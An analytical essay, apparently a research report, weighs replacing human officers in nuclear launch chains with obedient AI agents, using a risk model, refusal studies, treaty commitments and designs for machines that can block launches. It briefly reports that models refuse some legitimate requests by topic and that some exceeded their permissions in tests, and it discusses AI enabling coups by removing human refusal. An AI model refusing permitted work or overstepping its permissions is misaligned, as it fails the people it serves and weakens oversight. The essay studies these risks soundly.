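The results also go out of date quickly. None of these studies includes the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2, and a later version can react differently to the same warning, as GPT-4's successors did in the die-roll game. A government that wanted to rely on a model's refusal rate would have to measure it again after every update.

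Researchers can give the same AI model an order thousands of times, with and without signs that something is wrong, and record what it does. They can't do this with a launch officer, who would remember the earlier attempts. These tests could estimate refusal rates for justified and unsound orders far more precisely than any survey of soldiers, although the estimates would hold only for conditions like those in the test.

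### Neither obedient nor discerning

Today's models don't match the obedient agent. They refuse some legitimate requests, and some have exceeded their permissions in tests. In one setting, models came close to the obedient agent by complying with 98 percent of requests to cheat, but the same models refused almost everything in another setting.

The models also differ from doubting subordinates such as Petrov and Arkhipov, who judged by the evidence. The models' refusals seem to depend more on a request's subject and wording than on whether it is justified. At best, they resemble a soldier who refuses manifestly unlawful orders but also refuses some lawful ones because they mention a particular war.

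This combination could lead a model to refuse the wrong orders. At a launch post, a model like these would probably carry out a coded order that named no target, even if the president had given it in a rage. If the order described the city it would destroy, the model might refuse, even if the country had just suffered a nuclear attack. A military developer would have good reason to train out that refusal, since it threatens the always requirement. In doing so, the developer might also remove most of the model's other refusals.

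## When replacing people with obedient agents lowers or raises the risk

If a military trained the refusals out of its models, it would have something close to an obedient agent. Whether replacing people with such agents would make a country safer depends on how often people launch without orders, how often leaders give orders that nobody should carry out, and how often people would stop those orders. Nobody knows these rates, but a single comparison can show how large each would have to be to change the answer.

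### The comparison

Let u_H be the yearly rate of unauthorized launches when people hold the posts below the president, and u_M the rate when obedient agents hold them. The president gives unsound orders at a yearly rate b and justified orders at a yearly rate g. People refuse a share r_b of the unsound orders and a share r_g of the justified ones. L is the harm from a launch that should not happen, and C is the harm from failing to carry out a justified order.

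With people in the chain, the expected harm per year is

u_H·L + b(1 − r_b)L + g·r_g·C.

Obedient agents carry out every order, so with them it is

u_M·L + b·L.

Replacement lowers the expected harm if the second sum is smaller than the first. Canceling the b·L that appears in both gives the condition

(u_H − u_M)L + g·r_g·C > b·r_b·L.

The left side is the benefit of replacing people, which is fewer unauthorized launches and no refusals of justified orders. The right side is the harm from unsound orders that people would have stopped.

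An example with invented figures shows how the condition works, leaving out C for now. Suppose people launch without authority once in 10,000 years and machines once in 50,000, and a president gives an unsound order once in 1,000 years. Over a million years, people would make 100 unauthorized launches and machines 20, so replacement would prevent 80. There would also be 1,000 unsound orders. People would have to stop 80 of these to offset their 80 extra unauthorized launches, so the break-even refusal rate is 8 percent. Replacement lowers the risk if people would stop only 5 percent of unsound orders and raises it if they would stop 10 percent.

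Using the same L for every wrongful launch favors the machines. A rogue Minuteman crew with accomplices could fire at most its squadron's 50 missiles, while a president can order a strike by the whole force. If an unsound order did ten times as much harm as an unauthorized launch, the break-even refusal rate would fall to 0.8 percent. Machines could also make a larger unauthorized launch than people could, because a single forged order or corrupted model could affect every post. If such a launch did ten times as much harm as a rogue crew's, the machines' 20 launches would do more damage than the people's 100, and replacement would raise the risk even if people never refused an order.

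### Orders that leaders never give

The example assumes a president gives the same number of unsound orders no matter who receives them. But a leader who expects officers to refuse an order may decide not to give it. This anticipated refusal is a case of what political scientists call the "rule of anticipated reactions", which Friedrich discusses in a chapter of *Man and His Government*.

Suppose a president who knows that the whole chain will obey gives 10 percent more unsound orders, or 1,100 in a million years instead of 1,000. If people would refuse 5 percent of the original 1,000, the human chain produces 100 + 950 = 1,050 wrongful launches. The machines produce 20 + 1,100 = 1,120, so replacing people raises the risk. Without the extra orders, the machines would produce 1,020 and replacement would lower the risk.

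If k is the proportional rise in unsound orders, the condition becomes

(u_H − u_M)L + g·r_g·C > b(r_b + k)L.

A one-point rise in orders therefore does as much damage as the loss of one point of refusals. In the example, replacement helps only if r_b and k add up to less than 8 percent. If k is 10 percent, replacement does harm even if officers would never have refused, because k depends only on what the president expected them to do.

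The prospect of refusal deters a leader more when the leader has less to gain from a strike and more to lose if officers refuse. Suppose the leader values a completed strike at V, would lose D if officers refused, and expects them to refuse with probability r. Giving the order is worthwhile only if (1 − r)V is greater than rD. To deter the leader, D would have to be more than 19 times V if the chance of refusal were 5 percent, but only greater than V if it were 50 percent.

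D could be large, since a president whose officers refused a nuclear order might soon be out of office. But a president who believes that enemy missiles are on the way would care much more about responding. The fear of being refused is therefore most likely to restrain a leader who is angry or tempted by a first strike, and it offers little protection against a sincere response to a false alarm.

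Most research on this effect concerns governments that order troops to put down protests. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* presents a formal model in which soldiers are more likely to disobey if they believe their colleagues will, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to order repression. This mechanism is separate from punishment and moral norms. In a launch chain, it would mean that replacing even some of the officers with obedient AI could make the rest less willing to refuse, since they would have fewer colleagues who might join them.

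Leaders who need human helpers also have to justify themselves. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson told Filan that people trying to seize power must find reasons their supporters can accept, while AI systems could follow instructions "with far fewer qualms". The dice experiments, in which people cheated more when a machine did the reporting, are consistent with this.

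Armies do refuse grave orders. In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) examined 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which largely peaceful protesters demanded an authoritarian leader's removal and the police could not contain them. The military used large-scale violence against the protesters in 19 cases. In the other 21, just over half, it abandoned the leader, either by declining to use such violence (15 cases) or by staging a coup (six).

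That share is a poor guide to nuclear refusals because a launch officer has minutes to decide and sees almost nothing. The generals usually had days or weeks, could see the crowds, and had to consider their own futures under the next government. Many of the leaders in these cases also turned to the army despite the danger that it would desert them. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Their refusals probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, but the prospect of refusal had not kept anyone from giving the orders.

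A leader who fears refusal might also change the order instead of dropping it. *Repressive agent defections* (Frugé, 2019) uses a formal model to show how leaders can use repression strategically to keep their agents from defecting. A president could similarly ask for a smaller strike, wait for a crisis that makes the order look reasonable, or appoint a more compliant commander first. A smaller strike would kill fewer people, but appointing a new commander would only delay the attack.

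### Refusing the wrong orders

Replacement looks better when we add the harm from failed retaliation back into the example. Suppose k is zero, justified orders are as common as unsound ones, people refuse 5 percent of the justified orders, and each resulting failure to retaliate does as much harm as a wrongful launch. The break-even refusal rate for unsound orders then rises from 8 to 13 percent.

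How well people can tell the two kinds of order apart matters more than how often they refuse. If a crew cannot distinguish them at all, r_b and r_g are the same number, r, and the condition for replacement becomes

(u_H − u_M)L > r(b·L − g·C).

If g·C is larger than b·L, the right side is negative. Refusals then do more harm than good, and obedient agents are better at any value of r as long as they launch without authority no more often than people do. Refusals do more good than harm only if r_b/r_g is greater than g·C/(b·L). If justified orders were five times as common as unsound ones, and C and L were equal, people would have to refuse unsound orders at more than five times the rate at which they refuse justified ones.

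The size of C is partly a moral question. Once enemy warheads have landed, retaliation cannot save the people they killed, though it might destroy weapons the enemy has kept in reserve. Someone who thinks retaliation would mostly kill more civilians might set C close to zero, or even make it negative. The main argument for a large C is deterrence, although obedient subordinates would not change an enemy's doubts about the president.

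More certain retaliation may also provoke rivals. In Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, members of the British public saw Russia as more threatening, and were more willing to increase military spending, after an automated nuclear threat than after a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. Obedient agents, which leave the decision to a leader, might alarm people less.

### The argument for obedience

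People who would accept obedient agents can point out that even those who worry most about presidents consider the human safeguard weak. Blair, who wanted far stronger limits on launch authority, called insubordination "a weak reed" because military culture, training and law all teach obedience. He also noted that if it did work well, it could undermine civilian control of the military. Knight-Boyle reports that a service member who disobeys a lawful order can get up to five years' confinement in peacetime and the death penalty in war, so an officer who is unsure has a strong personal reason to comply.

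Doubting an order on the basis of poor information can also be worse than not doubting it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) analyzes a robot that infers what a person wants from that person's orders and departs from an order when it expects to do better. Such a robot can always do better than a blindly obedient one if it has a perfect model of the person's aims. But if its model leaves out something the person cares about, it disobeys too often and may do worse. A missile crew that does not know whether an attack is under way is in a similar position, because it lacks the fact most likely to justify the order.

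Refusals may also be rarest when unsound orders are most likely. General Kehler told Knight-Boyle that an unstable president starting a nuclear war out of nowhere was "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". Greg Weaver, another former official she interviewed, was more worried about a president who behaved erratically during a war, when there would be much less protection. A wartime strike is easier to defend legally. Weaver's example was an attack that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. It could count as proportionate if the president could show it would do so.

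Suppose nine out of ten unsound orders come during a war or an apparent attack, and officers refuse 2 percent of those and 50 percent of the rest. The overall refusal rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50, or 6.8 percent, which is below the 8 percent break-even. People usually imagine an unsound order given outside a crisis, but a high refusal rate in that scenario may add little to safety.

Defenders of sole presidential authority accept that the present system does not test an order's merits. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* argues against limits, but acknowledges that existing checks verify procedure and that few rules exist to certify that an attack is justified. On this view, judging the order is the president's job, and an obedient chain of command would reliably do what officers are already supposed to do.

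### The argument for keeping people

Feaver warned the senators that removing people from the launch sequence altogether would be "foolhardy in the extreme". He listed points where human judgment could matter: whether the president understood the options, whether advisers gave timely advice and the president heeded it, whether officers recognized an order as legal as well as authentic, and whether the crews carried it out. At each point, a person could catch a mistake that the system's designers never foresaw.

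His warning applies most directly to a system that also removes the president's decision, and obedient agents would leave that decision in place. It also rests partly on the judgment of earlier leaders, whose machines could do little more than follow fixed rules. A modern agent could notice that something was wrong and say so. But it would still proceed if the president confirmed the order, and it could not step in on its own the way Arkhipov did on the submarine's tower.

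Forethought, in its report on coups, calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power". Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order or "slow-roll" it, delaying it without openly refusing. If AI systems replaced these people, nobody would be left to refuse or delay. Aligning the systems well with their principal would not help, because a system that perfectly serves a leader staging a coup helps the coup succeed.

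The argument that obedient agents remove human resistance is stronger for coups than for nuclear launches. A coup needs many people to cooperate over hours or days, and most of them can see what they are taking part in. A nuclear launch needs far fewer people for a few minutes, and most of them do not know the target, so there is less resistance to lose. But soldiers who regret helping with a coup may still change sides the next morning, while nobody can recall a missile. Anyone who used obedient machines to seize the presidency would also gain control of the nuclear agents.

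People may also refuse more often under a dangerous leader. Suppose one president in ten gives 90 percent of all unsound orders, and officers who have watched this president for months refuse 15 percent of them. They refuse only 2 percent of the unsound orders that other presidents give. Overall, they refuse 13.7 percent of unsound orders, well above the break-even rate. Obedient agents would obey the dangerous president as readily as the others. This calculation is no better supported than the one about wartime orders, and the two give opposite results, so the answer depends heavily on when unsound orders come and who gives them.

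Leaders who refuse to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons may still be willing to replace officers with obedient agents, because those agents would leave the decision with the leader. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that political leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives. He cites a US law calling for a human in the loop and a 2024 agreement between President Biden and President Xi that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. These are reasons to expect leaders to keep the decision, but they don't show that leaders would keep sharing power with officers. Singer also notes that China's leaders want machines that follow human orders.

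### Post by post

Refusal is most useful when a subordinate knows something the leader does not. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, analyze this with the example of a guide dog, which should refuse to lead its blind handler into traffic. In their game, a leader proposes a step and a follower either carries it out or blocks it. The leader knows which steps reach the goal, but only the follower can tell which are harmful. If a safe route to the goal exists, optimal play reaches the goal, and the follower blocks only harmful steps. The leader can foresee this and can therefore trust the follower with the power to disobey.

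This works because the dog sees the traffic and the handler does not want to be hit. A launch crew usually sees less than the president, and a reckless president may know exactly what the strike will do and want it anyway. The game therefore fits a president misled by a false alarm much better than one acting in anger.

The game also has "safety traps", situations from which no harmless step leads to the goal. The follower can block harmful steps there forever, earning a reward each time, while the leader never reaches the goal. A command center that kept asking for confirmation until enemy warheads landed would similarly avoid a wrongful launch but fail to retaliate.

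**The warning analyst** is closest to the guide dog. The analyst sees the sensor data first, and the president wants to know whether the warning is true, so an obedient agent's orders would include reporting its doubts. Accuracy matters more than obedience at this post because a false warning can cause an unsound order. If half of the 1,000 unsound orders in the example came from false warnings, a machine that halved the false warnings would prevent 250 of those orders, about three times the 80 launches that replacement prevents elsewhere. A machine that produced 50% more false warnings would cause 250 more unsound orders. Either machine would also have to detect a real attack.

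Obedience is still a danger here if someone wants a false report. The Soviet staff who had to create a "missile attack" signal by hand before a first strike might have balked, but an obedient agent would have sent it as soon as the required orders arrived.

**The adviser** cannot refuse a launch order and can only try to change the president's mind. Blair described the emergency conference as the advisers' last chance to do so before the order goes out. Good advice reduces the number of unsound orders without blocking justified ones, so it avoids much of the always/never tradeoff. An obedient AI adviser could raise objections but would stop if the president told it to, while a human adviser might keep arguing, call the vice president or resign.

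Human advisers can also raise the risk. Blair called the military's pressure on a president to retaliate quickly "jamming," and he quoted General Lee Butler, who once led the strategic forces, as saying that the system was built to push the president toward launching under attack. Brzezinski was apparently ready to recommend retaliation against missiles that did not exist. Singer says that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days, and officials had time to reject them. An AI adviser that summarized the evidence faster could give the president more time to think, but current models give inconsistent advice, which would be a serious problem in a six-minute conference.

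**The authenticating officer** has the most useful power to refuse. This officer may hear the president's conversation with the advisers, or may take the call when the president phones without warning. Kehler said he would first have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If not, he would have paused to find out why the president was asking about nuclear weapons. A president who calls without warning knows he will have to speak to such an officer, so his expectation of being refused probably depends more on this post than on any below it.

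The same post carries a large risk of unauthorized use. Blair wrote that only the Pentagon war room and its alternate command centers hold the codes that go into a launch order. The crews assume that an order with matching codes came from the president, so a group of disloyal officers with those codes could send one that looked genuine. Replacing the officers at this post with obedient agents would remove both that danger and the best chance to question a real order.

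**The launch crew** can rarely judge whether an order is sound, so replacing it with an obedient agent removes little useful doubt. The replacement also does little to prevent unauthorized launches, because crews already need codes from above before they can fire. Missile submarines seem to be an exception, since according to Blair they would surface to confirm a launch order that came without an earlier rise in alert. But an obedient agent could follow that procedure as well as a human captain.

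An average for the whole chain can hide these differences. Suppose authenticating officers would stop 6 percent of unsound orders, and crews would stop 1 percent of those that got past the officers. Suppose also that replacing each group would prevent half of the 80 unauthorized launches in the example.

| Who becomes an obedient agent | Unauthorized launches prevented | Unsound orders no longer stopped | Change in wrongful launches per million years |
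|---|---|---|---|
| Launch crews only | 40 | about 9 | about 31 fewer |
| Authenticating officers only | 40 | about 59 | about 19 more |
| Both | 80 | about 69 | about 11 fewer |

Replacing both groups lowers the risk, but replacing only the crews lowers it almost three times as much. These figures leave out anticipated refusal. If replacing the officers led presidents to give even 2 percent more unsound orders, replacing both groups would also raise the risk.

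### What the evidence can rule out

No unauthorized nuclear launch has ever come to light. If an event has not happened in n years, a common statistical rule puts an upper limit of 3/n on its yearly rate, with 95 percent confidence. The nuclear-armed states have had these weapons for roughly 500 country-years in total, so the limit is about 0.6 percent per year for each country, assuming the risk was the same in every country and every year.

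That limit is far too loose to settle the question, because the historical record is consistent with a true rate for people of either 1 in 200 per year or one in a million. If the rate were 1 in 200, then with the example's other figures, replacement would be safer even if people refused every unsound order, as long as presidents did not then give many more such orders. If it were one in a million, people would already be safer than the machines in the example, and replacement would raise the risk at any refusal rate.

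| Quantity | Public evidence | Limit it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized launches by people (u_H) | None known | Below about 0.6% per year |
| Unauthorized launches by machines (u_M) | No country is known to have such a force | None |
| Unsound launch orders (b) | None known since 1945 | Below about 0.6% per year |
| Refusal of unsound orders (r_b) | Surveys of intentions; armies facing protesters | None |
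| Rise in unsound orders (k) | Formal models and examples from outside nuclear command | None |
| Justified launch orders (g) | No nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state | Below about 0.6% per year for orders to answer one |
| Refusal of justified orders (r_g) | None | None |
| Harm (L and C) | Depends on the size of the attack, the effect on deterrence and moral judgment | No single figure |

False alarms offer a little more information about b. Blair wrote that even the most serious false alarms of the Cold War never reached the president, but that in the decade or so before 2018, officials had notified presidents of a possible imminent threat on multiple occasions. If that happened once every two years, and one notification in 500 led to a mistaken order, false alarms alone would produce the example's rate of one unsound order in 1,000 years. None of the notifications so far has led to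 a launch, but there have been too few to tell whether the chance is one in 500, one in 50 or one in 50,000.

Researchers could estimate some of these quantities better. They could test obedient agents for unauthorized actions, though not often enough to prove a very low rate, and they could put officers through realistic exercises to see which orders they question. The effect of anticipated refusal is much harder to measure, because an order that a president considered and then dropped for fear of refusal may leave no record. Recorded refusals may therefore understate how much officers' doubts have prevented.

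## Ways to keep a check in the chain

Nobody knows how often officers would stop an unsound order, but a government can still decide whether it wants a check on its leader and where to put it. It can promise to keep people in the launch chain, require the leader to get someone's agreement, or build machines that are allowed to refuse. Most of these measures help guard against unsound orders but make the always requirement somewhat harder to meet, and several also affect the never requirement.

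### Promises to keep people in control

In 2021 Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States publicly rule out letting AI make decisions about nuclear use. He recalls in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, that people at the Defense Department found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that. A promise went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review anyway, partly because officials had "bigger fish to fry". It committed the government to keeping a person involved in every step essential to advising the president on starting or ending nuclear use, or to carrying out the president's decision.

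Britain and France adopted versions of this promise in the same year. The three governments also submitted a joint paper to the United Nations that promises human control over such actions but, as Shanahan notes, never mentions AI. Similar language appeared in the first draft of a State Department declaration on military AI but not in the final version.

China joined in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call this an agreement, only a sentence that both governments included in their accounts of the meeting. A month later Congress passed the defense authorization act for 2025, in which Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to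 carry out the president's nuclear decisions.

The broadest commitment is the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its first paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, and according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, no nuclear weapons state supported it.

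The three governments that made the 2022 promise opposed a resolution that resembles it. They may have objected to its scope, since it covers whole communications systems and refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. A companion resolution on military AI in general passed much more easily in committee that November, by 166 votes to 5, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

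These commitments differ in which people they would keep in the launch chain.

| Commitment | What people must control | Could obedient agents fill every post below the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | No, if each action needs its own human; yes, if one human is enough |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | The same actions, for "sovereign decisions" | The same uncertainty |
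| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Execution of the president's decisions | Probably not, but the wording is "should not compromise" |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Unclear; one supervisor might count as oversight |

A leader who decided alone and sent the order to a force of obedient machines would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement. McGuire understands the purpose of such promises in a similar way. He wants AI throughout the nuclear command system, for example in early warning, but thinks "pressing the button" must stay with the president. He expects officials to delegate many decisions after the first nuclear use, some of them probably to AI. Vaddi imagines a president approving one strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region attack their targets without further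 approval.

Section 1638 protects more people, since someone besides the president would have to act, but none of the commitments gives that person a right to refuse. A crew member who must turn a key could still leave it unturned, but would face the same punishment as today. Keeping people in the chain therefore leaves all three problems roughly unchanged: some justified orders might fail, some officers might launch without authority, and no one knows what share of unsound orders officers would stop.

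The promises also lack any means of verification. In November 2026, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) was still calling for agreements to turn the principle into operational safeguards. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended that month without a firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### What people in the chain get to see

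People can only question the information that reaches them, and AI may already have shaped it. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worries that a promise about the launch decision draws attention away from this problem. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many more ordinary sensors, intelligence tools and networks feed into them. One analyst might use a language model to help draft a report about an adversary's intentions. Another might then use that report in a nuclear assessment without knowing how it was written, and in a crisis might not have time to find out.

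Warning posts check satellite data against radar, but this check could weaken if the same AI model processed both. One error in the model could then appear in both results, and an analyst would mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

AI could also make warnings more accurate. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognize that a sensor is faulty. Such a tool might have caught the bad circuit of June 1980. But Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, because that judgment depends on political and military context that the system may lack.

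Strategic Command already uses AI for analysis. Its commander said in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted in Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Kimball warns that the speed AI makes possible could erode oversight of war plans as well as launch decisions.

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, describe how this erosion could happen. When a system requires decisions faster than people can think, they approve its recommendations in bundles, defer to it or change its settings without permission. A user of Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

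Their essay is about conventional war, in which commanders may face thousands of targets. A president makes one decision to start a nuclear war, so the comparison fits poorly there. It fits warning analysts better, because they handle many events, almost all of them harmless. Petrov overruled a much less reliable computer. An analyst who has seen a machine classify ten thousand events correctly will find it hard to overrule the next classification.

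Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to go further with fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how a nuclear force could suffer accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as their designers intended, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgment was central. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that all three assumptions may fail with AI.

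Reviews and disclosure are among the few remedies that could help with all three problems, because reviewers might find flaws that would block a valid order, let a forged one through, or mislead the president. But fixing those flaws would not stop a president who fully understands the situation from giving a reckless order. Reviewers would have to examine that risk separately by asking, at each post, who could stop such an order and what that person would know.

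### A second official

The most direct protection against a reckless order is to make the leader get someone else's consent. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before a president could use nuclear weapons first, the secretary of defense should have to certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. The Union of Concerned Scientists has suggested involving officials in the line of succession, such as the vice president and the Speaker of the House. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike.

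The choice of official matters because a president can dismiss the secretary of defense or the attorney general and look for a more compliant replacement, but can't dismiss the vice president or the Speaker. A Speaker from the opposing party would be more independent, but might know little about the war plans and might object for political reasons.

Requiring a second official's consent for retaliation would raise the risk that nobody could give a valid order. Suppose an attack leaves a 90 percent chance of reaching the president in time and, independently, a 90 percent chance of reaching the second official. The chance of reaching both is 81 percent, so the rule would nearly double that risk, from 10 to 19 percent. Designating successors for both would reduce the problem, but officials would then have to establish who had succeeded whom.

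Reformers usually avoid this drawback by applying the rule only to first use. But a president who launches because of a false alarm believes the enemy has already attacked, so the order would count as retaliation and need no consent. The rule would therefore restrain an angry president much more than a misinformed one. It could also be hard to apply in a war, when a president might claim that an enemy strike was imminent.

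Legal certification also tests only whether a strike is lawful, so the attorney general could block a spiteful order to destroy a city but might have to certify a lawful strike that was disastrously unwise. At the 2017 Senate hearing, former officials could not name the standard for deciding whether a nuclear strike was necessary and proportionate. An attorney general would face the same uncertainty with only minutes to resolve it.

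Obedient agents could make a consent rule stronger. Their designers could define the principal as two people acting together, so that an order from the president alone would have no more effect than an order from a stranger. The agents would not give in, as a human officer might, to an angry president who demanded to skip the second signature. The rule would also serve the never requirement, because a thief or forger would need both officials' credentials. The check would rest with the two officials and would not depend on the agents' judgment.

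This arrangement would protect against a reckless president only if the president could not change it alone. Otherwise, the president could order engineers to redefine the principal and no longer need a second official's consent. The power to change that definition would therefore need at least as much protection as the launch codes.

### More time to decide

Waiting is the best protection against a false alarm. Missiles from Russia take around half an hour to arrive, so a president who waited 45 minutes would normally know whether the warning was real.

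What a country would lose by waiting out an attack depends on its forces. Enemy warheads might destroy missiles in their silos, but submarines at sea would probably survive. A country could accept the loss of its silos if its submarines could do enough damage on their own and could still receive an order. But the attack might also kill the president during the wait, so a government that waited would depend more on predelegation or a clear succession.

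Congress could require a fixed delay, such as a day, before a nuclear first strike. This would give advisers time to object and an angry president time to calm down. It would also prevent the United States from quickly destroying a missile that an enemy was preparing to launch, if only a nuclear weapon could destroy it. How much that would weaken the always requirement depends on how often a rapid nuclear first strike would be justified, and many people think it never would be.

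Automation could give the president a few more minutes to decide without any new rule. Officers now take a minute or two to prepare and send the launch order, and silo crews need about two minutes to carry it out. Machines that did both almost instantly could add up to four minutes, a large gain when the president may have only six to decide. Vaddi also suggests that faster analysis of warning data could leave more time to choose between responding at once and riding out an attack.

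But military planners might instead use the time to wait longer for sensor data before calling the president, or to add new strike options to the briefing. A rival that saw American missiles become ready to launch four minutes sooner might also feel less secure and shorten its own decision time.

### A machine that can stop a launch but not start one

An obedient agent does nothing to stop an unsound order once the principal confirms it. Designers could instead add a machine whose only independent power is to block a launch. The president would still have to give the order, and people would still have to carry it out.

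The case for this design is that if the machine breaks down, it can't start a war by itself, though it may prevent a justified launch or miss an unsound order. Grimal and Pollard note in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that a malfunction matters less in a machine that cannot authorize force than in an autonomous weapon. The machine could also check that a valid order exists before a crew fires, which would help against rogue officers.

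Its designers would have to decide what should happen if the machine stops working. Requiring the machine's active approval for every launch favors the never requirement, but an enemy could then disarm the country by destroying or jamming the machine. Requiring the machine to send a signal to stop a launch, like the "inhibit" command in the Minuteman system, favors the always requirement, because the force could still retaliate if the machine were destroyed, though the check would be gone.

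Grimal and Pollard suggest that reviewing an order at several stages could add protection. It would also block more justified orders. Suppose five machines review an order in turn, and each independently blocks 30 percent of unsound orders and 1 percent of justified ones. Together they would block 83 percent of unsound orders (1 − 0.7⁵) and 4.9 percent of justified ones (1 − 0.99⁵). If the five were copies that always agreed, they would block the same 30 percent and 1 percent as a single machine. Adding copies would then make the system look safer without changing which orders it blocks.

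### A test for robot refusal

Grimal and Pollard, scholars of international law, have designed a detailed test for when a machine should refuse an order. They begin with human soldiers, whose duty to refuse orders differs between countries. Under the narrowest standard, which they associate with the United States, a soldier must refuse only an order that is manifestly unlawful. A middle standard requires refusal of any order that breaches the customs of war or applicable treaties. Under the widest standard, which draws on German practice, a soldier may also consider human dignity, the chance of success and whether the order fits national policy.

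They find the narrow standard too permissive and the wide one too abstract to program. Their machine would act like a military lawyer, checking each order against international law and then against the country's own rules of engagement, which are often stricter. It would also look for signs that the person giving the order was motivated by revenge or self-preservation.

In their nuclear scenario, two nuclear-armed countries are at war. A president orders an attack, and headquarters forwards the order to a submarine commander and to a general who oversees at least two other launch sites. Communications then fail. The submarine commander has what seems to be a valid order and no way to ask about it. They compare this situation with the film *Crimson Tide*.

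Suppose the target is a naval base next to a large city, a detail that is not in the original scenario but makes the steps easier to follow.

| Stage | Question | Result on the submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Did the order come from the president? | The codes match, so the review continues |
| Distinction | Is the target military? | Yes, so the review continues; an attack aimed at the city itself would fail here |
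| Proportionality | Is the expected civilian harm excessive for the military gain? | It may pass if strategic commanders have already approved the expected harm |
| Precautions | Could another weapon or method achieve a similar result with less harm? | If conventional missiles could do so, the machine blocks the launch |
| Wider rules | Does the order fit other law, military manuals and rules of engagement? | A conflict leads to refusal; otherwise the launch goes ahead |

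A machine using the narrow standard would probably let this strike proceed, because an attack on a naval base is not manifestly unlawful, while one using the widest standard would almost certainly stop it. The same model with the same information could obey the order or refuse it, depending on which country's standard of duty its programmers had followed.

The test has two weak points on the submarine. The proportionality check relies on approval from higher up, so it would not catch a terrible judgment about civilian deaths by the president and the commanders. The check on alternatives needs current information about enemy defenses and the conventional forces available. A submarine that had lost contact might not have this, so the machine would have to use information from before contact was lost. Grimal and Pollard recognize that review works best near the top of the chain, and ask whether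 the president's "football" could contain the AI system.

They also distinguish three kinds of refusal. In passive refusal, the machine reports its objection but lets a similar order through. In active refusal, it rejects the order but will consider similar ones. In preventative refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future. For nuclear weapons they prefer passive refusal, which would work like a "gut feeling" and leave strategic decisions with people. Yet elsewhere in the article they conclude that a machine should abort a nuclear launch if the test raises any "red flags". Those positions are hard to reconcile, because a machine that only warns its commander can't guarantee that the launch will stop.

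Passive refusal would still improve on the present system. The submarine commander would learn of a specific legal objection, which crews today almost never have the information to raise. But the general on land might have no such machine, or one with different data, and could launch while the submarine waited.

### Machines bound by law

The test depends on what counts as law. Grimal and Pollard discuss a robot ordered to obtain information "by any means necessary". If its government has issued a manual that permits torture, as American officials effectively did after 2001 by narrowing the definition, the robot should follow the treaty that forbids torture. National rules could explain international law but not weaken it.

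With nuclear weapons, this would stop a president from making an unlawful strike acceptable by changing the rules of engagement the night before. It would also require engineers to settle questions that courts and governments have left open. The International Court of Justice did not rule out every use of nuclear weapons, and the US Navy's handbook says no rule of international law prohibits using them against military targets. An American machine would probably follow the American reading, and a machine built by a government with a looser reading would refuse fewer orders.

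Even a perfect legal test would not stop an order based on false information. If the president ordered a proportionate strike on enemy missile silos in response to an attack that had never happened, a machine that trusted the warning data would find nothing wrong with the order.

### Intelligent disobedience

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky 2025) offers an approach, again modeled on the guide dog, that handles such mistakes better. The agent has to work through five steps: know its standing goals, understand the immediate instruction, infer the plan behind it, check whether that plan conflicts with the goals or the instruction, and respond by asking, suggesting an alternative or refusing.

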